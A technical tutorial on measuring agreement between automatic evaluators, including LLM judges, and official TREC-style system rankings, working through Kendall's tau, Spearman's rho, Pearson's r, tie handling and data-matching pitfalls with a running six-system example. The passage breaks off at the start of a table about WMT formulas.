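# Measuring agreement between automatic and official system rankings: Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Wilcoxon paired accuracy

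## Official and automatic leaderboards, and what agreement between them means

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores the output of other systems without a human judge. Some evaluators only count matching words, but many are now large language models that grade an answer given the question and a grading instruction. Researchers need to test an evaluator before anyone relies on it, which they call meta-evaluation. A common way to do this, as Balog, Metzler and Qin note in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), is to use the evaluator to rank systems that already have an official ranking, then compute how well the two rankings agree.

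Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Wilcoxon paired accuracy are three statistics for that last step. Rho is the correlation between the systems' positions in the two rankings. Tau compares the number of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Wilcoxon paired accuracy also works on pairs of systems, but it adds a significance test of whether the two systems in a pair really differ.

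Researchers want automatic evaluators because human judgment is slow and expensive. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, put the cost of one large evaluation campaign in the tens of thousands of dollars. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes another limitation, in a task where systems write reports that help readers judge the trustworthiness of news. The human scores are of high quality, but they cover only the systems entered in 2025, so a system built a year later has no score. A language model can grade the new system in minutes, but it is less clear whether the grade is reliable. Farzi and colleagues list several ways it could go wrong: the model may favour text in its own style, the system under test may share the evaluator's inner workings, or the model may have been trained on the test data.

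### How TREC produces an official ranking

Much of the practice comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. TREC is divided into tracks, each covering one search problem. The organisers of a track publish a collection of documents and a set of topics, which are statements of what a user wants to know. Each team submits its system's output for every topic, and TREC calls each submission a run. NIST's assessors, usually contractors with a background in analysis, then judge the output. They cannot read everything, so for search tasks they normally judge a pool of the top documents from each run. The organisers use these judgments to score each run on each topic, average the scores over the topics, and sort the runs by the average. The sorted list is the leaderboard, although TREC insists that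 nobody "wins" and forbids teams to advertise with it.

The 2025 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search a collection and write an answer from what they find, is a full-scale example of the procedure. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received 105 topics, each a request of two or three sentences, and that 12 groups submitted 46 runs for the search part. Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request each one answered. The organisers used the grades to compute nDCG@30, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a run ranks the best passages near the top of its first thirty. The top run averaged .693 and the bottom one .265.

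An automatic evaluator has to reproduce the official ranking of systems but not their scores, because absolute scores depend on who judges relevance. People disagree about what is relevant, and the same person's judgments change over time. *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 TREC topics. The experimenters ranked the same runs repeatedly, each time with a different combination of judgments. The absolute scores changed with the assessor, but the rankings correlated highly with one another. Voorhees concluded that a score such as .693 has no meaning by itself, and that a test of this kind shows how systems compare. By this standard, an automatic evaluator that grades more generously than people do is acceptable as long as the order of the systems stays the same.

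### Two tables of scores

Every comparison uses two tables, each with one row per system and one column per topic. Each cell in the official table holds a system's score on a topic under the official judgments, and the same cell in the automatic table holds the score that the evaluator gave. In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues propose a TREC track that compares such evaluators. Each team's evaluator would fill the automatic table by returning a grade, say from 0 to 10, for every combination of topic and run. Once the human judgments were out, the organisers would compare the resulting leaderboard with the official one.

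For the search runs of the 2025 RAG track, each table has 46 rows, one per run, and 22 columns, one for each of the 105 topics that the assessors judged, for a total of 1,012 cells. Averaging each row gives the leaderboard, with one score per run. Upadhyay and colleagues computed both an official leaderboard and an automatic one, in which a group of language models replaced the assessors. The two leaderboards agree on the best run and the runner-up, but the run ranked fourth in the official leaderboard is eighth in the automatic one.

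Rho and tau are usually computed from each system's average score. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, instead uses the difference between two systems' scores on each topic, and tests whether those differences favor one system more consistently than chance in the choice of topics would explain. Suppose one system averages .62 and another .61. The leaderboard is the same however their scores vary by topic, but the result of a paired test is not. If the better system is ahead by exactly .01 on every topic, a paired test with a couple of dozen topics will show a significant difference. If instead each system wins half of the topics, by margins of up to .50, and one ends up .01 ahead on average, the test will show no significant difference.

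Averaging also hides an evaluator's mistakes, since a grade that is too high on one topic can offset a grade that is too low on another. Upadhyay and colleagues computed tau on the run averages, separately for each topic and then averaged, and over all run-topic pairs together. Agreement was strong on the run averages, and the scatter grew at the finer levels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), by Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, cites work on conversational systems in which the system-level rho was 1 while agreement on individual labels ranged from .12 to .61, depending on the measure. A tau of .8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scores it was computed from. Published comparisons mostly use run averages.

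### Six systems and three evaluators

An invented example makes the statistics easier to compare. Six systems, A to F, have official averages of .62, .61, .55, .54, .43 and .30. Three automatic evaluators, X, Y and Z, rank the same systems.

| System | Official average | Official rank | Rank by X | Rank by Y | Rank by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .62 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | .61 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
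| C | .55 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | .54 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| E | .43 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| F | .30 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Evaluator X produces the order B A D C E F. It swaps A with B and C with D, and the official averages within each pair differ by only .01. Evaluator Y produces A B D C F E. It ranks A and B correctly but swaps C with D and E with F, and the official averages of E and F differ by .13. Evaluator Z reproduces the official order.

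### Three questions that one agreement figure can blur

The six systems form fifteen pairs, and evaluators X and Y each reverse two of them. Any statistic that only counts pairs will therefore rate X and Y as equally good at reproducing the overall order. That is fair for someone who needs only a rough ranking of systems of mixed quality.

**Does it find the best systems?** Y does, but X puts the wrong system first. A research group testing whether its new method beats the strongest existing one cares little about the order of E and F. Two rankings can agree strongly overall and still disagree about the top systems. RAGTIME, a 2025 TREC track in which systems write reports from news in several languages, scored its shorter reports both by hand and with an automatic tool. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues report a tau of .622 between the two rankings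 on the track's combined measure, which they call a strong correlation. But among the 47 multilingual runs, the run that came second under human assessment came 21st under the tool, and the tool's top run came fifth under human assessment. An automatic evaluator can also overrate a system built to score well on it. Balog and colleagues describe one such submission, examined by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, that placed fifth in an automatic ranking and 28th in the manual one.

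**Does it detect the same real differences?** Agreement on the order or the top of the list doesn't settle this. Balog and colleagues compared several search systems on 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, using human labels and then labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the human labels, one system beat another by .731 to .673, a highly significant difference (p < .001). Under the model's labels, the same system still won, by .916 to .881, but the difference was no longer significant. A rank correlation counts that pair as agreement because the order is the same, but a researcher who had only the model's labels would have reported no reliable improvement. The opposite error also occurred: for another pair, the difference was significant under the model's labels but not under the human labels.

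This is why evaluator Z may still fail a paired test despite its perfect order. If its scores vary widely from topic to topic, the test may not separate even E from F, although their official averages are .13 apart. Checking this requires the cells, not just the ranks in the table. The cells may also favour X. If the official cells give no good ground for separating A from B, or C from D, then X's two swaps do not contradict anything the official data established, while Y's swap of E and F probably does.

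Many disputes about whether language models can replace human judges seem to come down to these questions. Some people cite a high tau over dozens of systems of very uneven quality. Others, including Balog and colleagues, object that practitioners mostly compare a few strong systems, or small variations of a single one, and that a high tau over a mixed field is poor evidence about that task. Both sides can be right, since the same evaluator can rank a mixed field well and still rank a few strong systems poorly.

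### What "official" stands for

An official ranking may not rest entirely on human judgments, and it may not be correct. RAGTIME needed 25,032 judgments on whether a cited document supports a sentence in a report. An accident in handing out the work left 7,961 of them undone, and the organisers filled the gap with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Lawrie and colleagues then recomputed the scores twice, once assuming that every missing judgment would have been favourable and once assuming that none would. For the share of supported sentences, the ranking with the model's labels had a tau of .91 with the pessimistic version but only .48 with the optimistic one. The model was about as strict as the pessimistic assumption, so the high tau does not show that its labels were correct. For the longer reports, the track's scores come entirely from an automatic tool, which uses lists of expected facts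 that people wrote.

This can distort a meta-evaluation. Farzi and colleagues tested evaluators against official RAGTIME scores, which came from a tool running on a Llama model. An evaluator built on another Llama model agreed with those scores better than one built on Qwen, a model from a different family. They found this unsurprising. Such agreement measures, at least partly, how much one language model resembles another.

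Even a purely human ranking is an estimate, because it rests on a sample of topics. The assessors of the 2025 RAG track picked their 22 topics by preference. In the data that Farzi and colleagues released, RAGTIME has 16 assessed topics out of 122. A different selection would shift every average a little, and runs with nearly equal averages could swap places. In the example, A's lead of .01 over B could easily disappear on another set of topics, and an official ranking made from that set would then order the two runs as X does. Two equally valid official rankings would therefore agree only up to a limit, called the noise ceiling, and an evaluator can hardly be shown to do better than that.

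## Matching the systems, topics and scores before comparing

An evaluator can fall short of the noise ceiling for reasons unrelated to its grades. The official and automatic tables may cover different systems or topics, and the software that compares them must choose how to handle the mismatches. TREC AutoJudge's *autojudge-evaluate*, a tool built for TREC's proposed track on automatic evaluators, computes correlations between an official leaderboard and one or more automatic ones. Each of these choices is a command-line option in the tool.

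### Systems missing from one table

A run may be missing because the assessors never judged it, the evaluator crashed on it, or the two files spell its name differently. By default, autojudge-evaluate keeps all runs, but the user can restrict it to runs in both tables. Another option sets whether the tool responds to a mismatch by raising an error, warning, skipping the run, or filling in a score of 0.0. The mode that fills in 0.0 is confusingly named "default", and the sample command in the documentation uses it.

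One such zero can lower tau sharply. Suppose evaluator Z would reproduce the official order A B C D E F, but A is missing from its output and the tool gives it 0.0. A drops from first to last, and the automatic order becomes B C D E F A. This reverses 5 of the 15 pairs, all those that include A, so tau falls from 1 to (10 − 5)/15 = .33. If the user removes A from both tables instead, the two rankings of the other five systems are identical and tau stays at 1.

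Replacing a missing score with zero can also inflate an evaluator's agreement with the official ranking. One of Y's two mistakes is ranking F above E. If F is missing from Y's output, the zero moves F to the bottom, its correct position. This removes the mistake and raises tau from .73 to .87.

The official table often has larger gaps. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, report that NIST received 146 runs of generated answers for the 2024 RAG track and had the resources to assess 45. Running an evaluator on all 146 and filling the missing official scores with 0.0 would tie 101 runs for last place. Those runs form 5,050 of the 10,585 pairs, and the official data contain nothing about their order. Leaving out the unassessed runs is better than relying on how a statistic handles ties.

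Scores for single topics within a run can also be missing. The generation task of the 2025 RAG track has 51 runs and 105 topics in the data that Farzi and colleagues released, but they count only 5,332 answers, 23 fewer than the expected 5,355. If all 23 are missing from one run, scoring them as zero cuts its average by more than a fifth. If 23 runs lack one each, it cuts each run's average by about one per cent. A zero seems fair where the system returned nothing, since a user would have received nothing, but it is unfair where the system answered and the evaluator failed to return a grade. TREC AutoJudge's *AutoJudge Base*, a library for writing evaluators, lets the developer supply the list of expected topics and choose whether a gap causes an error. An error is the safer choice at that stage because the developer can still rerun the evaluator.

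Search evaluation has an older form of the same problem. When a run retrieves an unjudged document, researchers usually count it as non-relevant, which amounts to filling in a zero. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tested the effect of this on TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track. They kept 256 human judgments per topic, treated the rest as missing, and compared the resulting system rankings with those from the complete judgments. With zeros for the missing judgments, rho was .33 for nDCG over the top ten results. When language models supplied the missing labels, rho was between .64 and .85, depending on the model and prompt.

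### Which topics go into the averages

A language model can grade all 105 topics of the 2025 RAG track, but assessors judged only 22. Autojudge-evaluate keeps all topics unless the user asks for only the shared ones. Farzi and colleagues also used all topics in their baseline experiments, averaging each evaluator's grades over them.

Averaging the automatic scores over all 105 topics gives a steadier mean than averaging over the 22 assessed topics, but it is a poor way to test the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives exactly the grades the assessors would have given on every topic. If system A narrowly leads system B on the 22 assessed topics but trails it over all 105, the evaluator ranks B first, and the comparison counts that as an error even though every grade was right.

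Restricting both tables to the shared topics removes this problem. Per-topic correlations and paired tests require this restriction anyway, because they need a score from both tables for each run and topic. The all-topics figure is still useful for judging whether an automatic leaderboard over 105 topics can stand in for the official one. Reporting both figures requires running the tool once more.

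Farzi and colleagues also offer a smaller version of their data that contains only the assessed topics and each team's top-priority run. This version is already matched and omits most near-duplicate runs, but it reduces the generation task from 51 runs to 13.

Precomputed averages also no longer apply once the topics are restricted, because they cover the original set of topics. For example, NIST's published summaries give an average for each run and measure on a line marked "all", such as .0772 for a run named watmed. Autojudge-evaluate has an option to recompute the official averages from the per-topic scores, and it can also check stored averages against recomputed ones.

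The two tables may differ because they divide by different numbers of topics. Suppose system C answered only 20 of 22 topics and its official score of .55 is the average over those 20. Dividing the same total by 22 gives .50, which puts C below D, at .54. Either rule is defensible, but both tables have to use the same one.

### Three levels of agreement

Once the tables match, there are three levels at which to compare them.

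**Run level.** Compute one correlation over the systems' averages. This shows whether the evaluator would produce the same leaderboard.

A topic-level comparison correlates the official and automatic scores of all systems on each topic, then averages the correlations across topics. The average shows how well the automatic scores agree with the official scores about which systems did well on individual topics. Developers need this to find out where a system fails.

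**Label-level** agreement compares single grades, such as the grade of one passage or one answer. The usual measures are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance agreement. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Autojudge-evaluate has a separate command for these measures. This level matters most when the automatic grades themselves will be used, for instance to fill gaps in a set of human judgments.

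A correlation pooled over all run-topic pairs, like the one Upadhyay and colleagues computed, mixes the quality of systems with the difficulty of topics. Suppose one system officially scores .80 on an easy topic and .40 on a hard one, and a second system scores .70 and .30. An evaluator gives the first system .50 and .90, and the second .40 and .80. It ranks the first system higher on both topics and on average, so tau is 1 at the run level and at the topic level. Over the four pooled scores, however, two pairs agree and four disagree, so tau is −.33. All four disagreements arise because the evaluator is wrong about which topic is hard, which doesn't affect how it ranks the systems.

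### How far apart the levels can be

Pradeep and colleagues computed these correlations for AutoNuggetizer, an evaluator for long answers. A nugget is a fact that a good answer should contain. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads passages that a model has graded as related to the topic, lists the nuggets, and marks each one as vital or merely useful. It reads every system's answer and labels each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

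The pipeline scored all 301 topics of the 2024 RAG track, but the study used only the 45 runs and 56 topics that the assessors had fully judged. For 36 topics, the assessors edited a list of nuggets that the model had drafted. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic. In both groups, they matched nuggets to answers by hand, without seeing the model's decisions.

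At the run level, tau for the main score was .887 on the 36 topics and .727 on the 20, which corresponds to roughly 56 and 135 reversed pairs out of 990 pairs of runs. A second score, which counts all nuggets, gave .901 and .758. Part of the drop comes from the smaller number of topics, since a 20-topic subset of the first group gave .826. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may have occurred because the model's draft anchored the assessors who edited it. If so, .887 is somewhat too high, and .727 is the better estimate of agreement with independent human work.

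Agreement was much lower at the finer levels, with an average per-topic tau between .360 and .539 and a pooled tau over all topic-run combinations between .297 and .438. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the evaluator can stand in for manual assessment of whole runs but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

In another version, people supplied the nuggets and the model only matched them to answers. On the 36 topics, the per-topic tau for the main score rose from .490 to .662 and the pooled tau from .328 to .599, while run-level agreement was strong in both versions. So run-level agreement may barely change even when an evaluator improves a lot.

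Researchers working on conversational systems had found this gap years earlier. Dietz and colleagues take their example of a perfect system-level rho from *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which tested 17 automatic metrics on replies in casual conversation. Three of the metrics ranked the systems exactly as people did. The accompanying figures of .12 to .61 are correlations between metric scores and human ratings for individual replies. The .12 belongs to F-1, which counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply, and the .61 to a model trained to predict whether a reply fits the conversation.

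The perfect rho is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranking had only four entries: three chatbots and a person who wrote fresh replies. The person's replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 and the best chatbot's 3.47. Four entries have 24 possible orders, so a metric that scored at random would produce the right one about once in 24 tries, and Mehri and Eskenazi tried 17 metrics.

### When errors cancel and when they do not

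An evaluator's error on a cell has up to three parts: random noise, a shift that is the same for every system, and a shift that depends on the system.

Averaging over topics reduces the noise in an evaluator's scores. Suppose that E, with an official average of .43, leads F, with .30, by .13 on every topic, and that the evaluator's score for each system on each topic includes random noise with a standard deviation of .20. On a single topic, the noise in the difference between the two systems has a standard deviation of .20 × √2, or about .28, so the evaluator puts F ahead on roughly a third of topics. Averaged over 22 topics, the noise falls to .28/√22, or about .06, and F comes out ahead less than 2% of the time. For this pair alone, the expected tau is about .35 at the topic level and .97 at the run level. Noise of that size would account for much of the pattern that Pradeep and colleagues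 found. Even after averaging, the evaluator would order A and B, which are only .01 apart, little better than chance.

A shift that all systems share changes their average scores but not their ranking. The usual cause is a language model that grades too generously. In the experiment by Gienapp and colleagues, the models' labels reached an alpha of only .32 to .58 against the human labels, well below the .80 that researchers commonly take as reliable. The models marked far more documents as relevant than people did, but they did so for all systems alike, and the ranking mostly stayed the same. In AutoNuggetizer, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors on the nuggets they had edited. It chose "partly supported", which earns nothing in the main score, for 19% of its decisions, compared with 7% for the assessors.

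Averaging over more topics does not remove a shift that depends on the system. Suppose evaluator Y overrates F's style of answer by .15 on every topic. F's automatic average is then .45, which puts it above E at .43, and adding topics only makes the wrong order more certain. An evaluator can therefore do well on single labels and badly on the ranking. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that on one dataset the metric BERTScore agreed best with human ratings of single replies but ranked the systems poorly. More commonly, metrics that were weak on single replies did much better on systems, and the paper suggests that averaging had reduced their noise.

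Such a shift is easy to exploit. Mehri and Eskenazi built a fake chatbot that answered everything with the same string of ten very common words and punctuation marks. It beat a trained model by 3.6 points on F-1.

Dietz and colleagues showed how the problem could arise with current systems. They took the 60 best search runs of the 2024 RAG track and graded them with UMBRELA, a language-model evaluator that imitates relevance assessors. Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking of the runs and the human ranking was .84. They then re-sorted the results of every run by UMBRELA's grades. A developer might reasonably do this, since the re-sorted runs were also better by human judgment.

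On the re-sorted runs, tau between the two rankings fell to .63, and to .44 among the top 20. Twelve runs scored above .95 with UMBRELA's judgments and between .68 and .72 with the assessors' judgments. Re-sorting moves the passages that UMBRELA overrates to the top of each list, where nDCG gives them the most weight, so errors that had been scattered through the lists now all inflate the scores.

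## Computing Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, with and without ties

If no two of the 60 runs have the same score, UMBRELA's fall in tau from .84 to .63 means that the number of pairs it put in the wrong order rose from about 142 to about 327, out of 1,770. Any tau can be converted this way because it is a rescaled count of pairs in the wrong order. Spearman's rho depends on how far each system moved in the ranking, so the same mistakes can produce quite different values of rho and tau.

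### Kendall's tau

For n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

You can count D by hand by listing the automatic ranks in the systems' official order and, for each rank, counting the smaller ranks to its right. Evaluator X's list is 2 1 4 3 5 6. The 2 has one smaller rank to its right (the 1), the 4 has one (the 3), and the others have none, so D = 2, C = 13 and tau = 11/15 = .733. Evaluator Y's list, 1 2 4 3 6 5, also has two discordant pairs, so its tau is the same. Evaluator Z has no discordant pairs, so its tau is 1.

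D is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) interprets tau this way. X needs two such swaps. Given a published tau, the share of discordant pairs is (1 − tau)/2. The remaining share is the pairwise accuracy, which is 13/15 or .867 for X, so when there are no ties, tau and pairwise accuracy can each be computed from the other.

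*How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* describes Qaviar, a program that scored answers automatically. The paper compares Qaviar's ranking of 41 systems with the official ranking from TREC's 1999 question-answering track, which combined the judgments of three human assessors. Tau was .920, or about 33 discordant pairs out of 820. Rankings based on a single assessor per question had an average tau of .956 with the official ranking, or about 18 discordant pairs. Qaviar's ranking therefore had nearly twice as many discordant pairs as the average single-assessor ranking, although the tau values differ by only .036.

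Tau is also coarse. With six systems, it can take only 16 values, one for each number of discordant pairs from 0 to 15. Equal taus like those of X and Y are therefore common when few systems are compared. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found only 11 distinct values of pairwise accuracy among 21 translation metrics tested on 14 systems, and five of the metrics had the same value.

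### Spearman's rho

Rho starts from d, the difference between a system's two ranks. Without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Under evaluator X, systems A, B, C and D each move one place and E and F keep their ranks, so the sum of d² is 4. With n = 6, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, and rho = 1 − 24/210 = .886. Systems C, D, E and F each move one place under Y, so rho is again .886. Z has a rho of 1.

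The same two mistakes therefore produce a tau of .733 and a rho of .886. Rho is usually larger in practice too. NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, ran a 2026 task in which teams built evaluators for long research reports. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a rho of .707 and a tau of .559 for the best team's overall scores, and rho was higher than tau for all eight teams in the final run. A rule of thumb such as "above .8 is good" means something different for each statistic, and a rho from one paper cannot be compared with a tau from another.

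### When one system moves a long way

Two more automatic orders separate the statistics properly.

| Automatic order | Discordant pairs | Tau | Sum of d² | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F A B C D E | 5 | .333 | 30 | .143 |
| C B A F D E | 5 | .333 | 14 | .600 |

In the first order, F jumps from last place to first and pushes every other system down one place. The jump contributes 5² = 25 to the sum, and the other five moves add 5. In the second order, no system moves more than two places, and the squares add to only 14.

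The sum of d² is exactly twice the total found by adding up how many places apart the two systems in each discordant pair are in the official ranking. In the first order, F is wrongly ahead of A, B, C, D and E, which are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 places away from it. These distances add up to 15, and doubling gives 30. In the second order, the discordant pairs are A–B, B–C and E–F, each one place apart, and A–C and D–F, each two places apart. These distances add up to 7, and doubling gives 14. Rho, like tau, therefore depends on the discordant pairs, but it weights each pair by its distance in the official ranking, so reversing A and F counts five times as much as reversing A and B.

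The choice between rho and tau depends on what the evaluator is for. Tau suits someone who will use the evaluator to choose between two systems at a time, because each discordant pair is one wrong choice and tau counts those pairs. Rho is better for detecting that an evaluator badly misjudges a particular kind of system. A submission built to score well on the evaluator, like the one that placed fifth automatically and 28th by hand, produces one large rank difference among many small ones, and rho gives it more weight by squaring the differences.

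Rho has a weakness here because differences in rank are a poor measure of differences in score. In the official 2025 RAG track results that Upadhyay and colleagues report, the runs in sixth to ninth place are within .0024 of each other on nDCG@30, while the last two runs are .055 apart. A run can fall three places in the first group over a negligible difference in score, yet rho gives that fall nine times the weight of a one-place move at the bottom.

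### What Pearson's r adds

Pearson's r, the ordinary linear correlation, is computed from the scores themselves, so it reflects the gaps between them. Rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Suppose X's and Y's scores are the official averages, except that each evaluator swaps the scores within each of the two pairs it gets wrong. Then r is .997 for X, whose swaps involve gaps of .01, and .774 for Y, which swapped E's .43 with F's .30. Rho and tau are each the same for both evaluators.

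However, Pearson's r is sensitive to outlying systems. Suppose an evaluator scores A to F as .70, .72, .74, .76, .78 and .10. It reverses the order of the five best systems and ranks only the weakest correctly. Tau is −.333 and rho is −.143, but r is .77, because F is far from the others in both tables and dominates the calculation. One broken submission can therefore make almost any evaluator look good by this measure. Pearson's r also assumes a straight-line relation, so an evaluator with a perfect order but an uneven scale scores below 1.

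In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed a variant for scores on single translations. It correlates the score differences between pairs of translations of the same text instead of the raw scores. This keeps information about the size of the gaps but removes comparisons between different texts.

### What a tie means

All the formulas above except Pearson's r assume that no two systems have the same score. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains that a tie can mean either that the systems really belong at the same rank or that they have a true order the scores don't show because of rounding or noise.

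*Weighting by Tying* (2023) treats ties according to what they mean. If a tie means equality, two rankings that tie the same pair agree about it and deserve credit. If a tie means that the order is unknown, the underlying orders might agree or disagree, so the result should be the whole set of correlations that the possible orders allow.

Statisticians have mostly taken the second view. The statistician who wrote as "Student" adapted rho to ties more than a century ago, and Woodbury later suggested a different correction. Kendall applied both ideas to tau, using Woodbury's for tau-a and Student's for tau-b.

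### Tau-a, tau-b and gamma

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so C − D is the same in all three statistics. Only the denominator differs:

- tau-a = (C − D) / all pairs
- tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs the official ranking separates × pairs the automatic ranking separates)
- gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma, which the statisticians Goodman and Kruskal introduced, leaves out every pair that either ranking ties.

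An evaluator that ties A with B and C with D, but orders every other pair correctly, has 13 concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and two ties. Tau-a is 13/15 = .867. The official ranking separates all 15 pairs and the evaluator separates 13, so tau-b is 13/√(15 × 13) = 13/13.96 = .931. Gamma is 13/13 = 1. The table adds two evaluators that tie more pairs, and gives rho computed by the method described below.

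| Evaluator | C | D | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties A with B and C with D | 13 | 0 | .867 | .931 | 1 | .971 |
| Ties A to E, puts F last | 5 | 0 | .333 | .577 | 1 | .655 |
| Ties all six | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The second row shows the problem with gamma: the evaluator can only identify the worst system, yet its gamma is still perfect. Gamma is useful for describing the pairs an evaluator does not tie, but it needs to be reported with the share of tied pairs.

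Tau-a is the average of the ordinary tau over every way of breaking the ties, as Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*. The evaluator in the first row allows four orders, depending on which of A and B and which of C and D goes first. Their taus are 1, .867, .867 and .733, and the average is .867. Under tau-a, an evaluator therefore neither gains nor loses, on average, by breaking its ties at random. A single tie-break can still change the result, here from .733 to 1. In Urbano and Marrero's example, which has six items and one three-way tie, the possible values run from .2 to .6 around a tau-a of .4.

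Tau-b is higher on average when ties are left in place than when they are broken at random. The same evaluator has a tau-b of .931 with its two ties, but would average .867 if it guessed their order.

Urbano and Marrero recommend tau-a when one ranking is the truth and contains no ties, since the evaluator should then separate every pair. They recommend tau-b for measuring how well two observers agree when neither is the standard. An official leaderboard usually serves as the truth, which favors tau-a unless the leaderboard has ties. When A and B are tied officially and the evaluator orders every other pair correctly, tau-a is at most 14/15 = .933. It has that value whether the evaluator ties A and B or separates them, while tau-b is 1 if it ties them and .966 if it separates them. Tau-b is therefore the more sensible choice for a leaderboard with official ties.

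Software often applies one version of tau without stating which. The `kendalltau` function in Python's SciPy library computes tau-b by default, while the R package *ircor*, available on CRAN, has separate functions for plain tau, tau-a and tau-b. Papers also use the names inconsistently, and some define Kendall's tau as (C − D)/(C + D), which is gamma.

### Average ranks for rho

For rho, each tied system gets the average of the places its tied group occupies. In the first evaluator's ranking, A and B each get rank 1.5, C and D each get 3.5, and E and F keep 5 and 6. Rho is then Pearson's r between the two columns of ranks, which is .971.

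The shortcut formula with d² happens to give .971 here as well, but it is valid only without ties, as Joty, Guzmán and colleagues (2017) state in *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation*. For the evaluator that separates only F, the shortcut gives .714 instead of .655. For the one that ties everything, it gives .5. An astronomy paper, *Large-scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies*, shows that this .5 appears whatever the number of items, and recommends breaking ties at random when they are common. But the shortcut causes the problem, since Pearson's r on the average ranks is correctly undefined for a constant evaluator, whose ranks have no variance.

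Woodbury's version of rho averages over all ways of breaking the ties, as tau-a does. It gives .943 for the first evaluator and 0 for the constant one.

Sorting tied systems by name, which a spreadsheet may do automatically, is worse than any of these. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties between documents by their identifiers inflated the similarity of rankings, because both rankings then put the tied documents in the same artificial order. In the running example, the official order happens to be alphabetical, so an evaluator that gave all six systems the same score would have a tau of 1 after such a sort.

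### Where ties come from

Language models that grade on a short scale are the main source of ties. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to score translated segments, mostly single sentences, from 0 to 100. Without a human translation to compare against, GPT-4 gave about 60% of the segments a score of 95. But no two systems tied once the scores were averaged over the roughly 2,000 segments in each language pair, because better systems received more 95s.

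Averaging removes fewer ties when there are only a few dozen topics. Suppose an evaluator grades each answer with a whole number from 0 to 10 on the 22 assessed topics of the 2025 RAG track. The averages are then multiples of 1/22. If all 46 search runs average between 6 and 8, only 45 values are possible, so at least two runs must tie. On a single topic, there are at most 11 possible grades for 46 runs, so many runs must tie.

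The other source of ties is duplicate submissions. Two runs in the 2025 RAG track, anserini_bm25_top100 from the organisers and Anserini_bm25_only from a participating group, have identical scores on all three measures that Upadhyay and colleagues report (.3468, .2900 and .1107). Both names refer to the Anserini search toolkit's implementation of BM25, a long-established keyword-matching formula, so the two teams almost certainly submitted the same baseline. The runs occupy places 41 and 42, so each gets rank 41.5. One tied pair among 1,035 hardly changes tau.

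Rounding can also create a tie. Two other runs in that table both have .5957 on nDCG@30 but differ slightly on the other two measures. Their nDCG@30 averages may well differ before rounding, so a tau computed from the printed table could differ slightly from one computed from the original scores.

Chen and colleagues' results show how much ties can matter within single topics. Their task had 16 reports per question, and they computed tau-b, rho and a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct only if people also tied the two reports. On readability, the model DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a plain judge, had a rho of .401 and a tau-b of .322, while the best overall team, RSLIR, had .398 and .277. But RSLIR's accuracy was much higher, at .634 against .442 for DeepSeek. Without ties, a tau of .322 corresponds to an accuracy of about .66, so DeepSeek must have tied many reports that people had separated.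 These ties lowered its accuracy much more than its tau-b. One team in the task, SCUNLP, named ties as a major source of error for judges that give a single overall grade. It scored about twenty criteria separately and combined them, which produced scores without ties.

### How WMT changed its mind

WMT, an annual machine translation conference (originally a workshop), has long tested automatic metrics against human ratings. For whole systems it used rho in 2012 and Pearson's r in 2014, and ties were rarely an issue. For single segments it used forms of Kendall's tau and repeatedly changed the rule for ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) collects the formulas. The table applies them to the evaluator that ties A with B and C with D, where T is the number of pairs that only the evaluator ties.

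| WMT years | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
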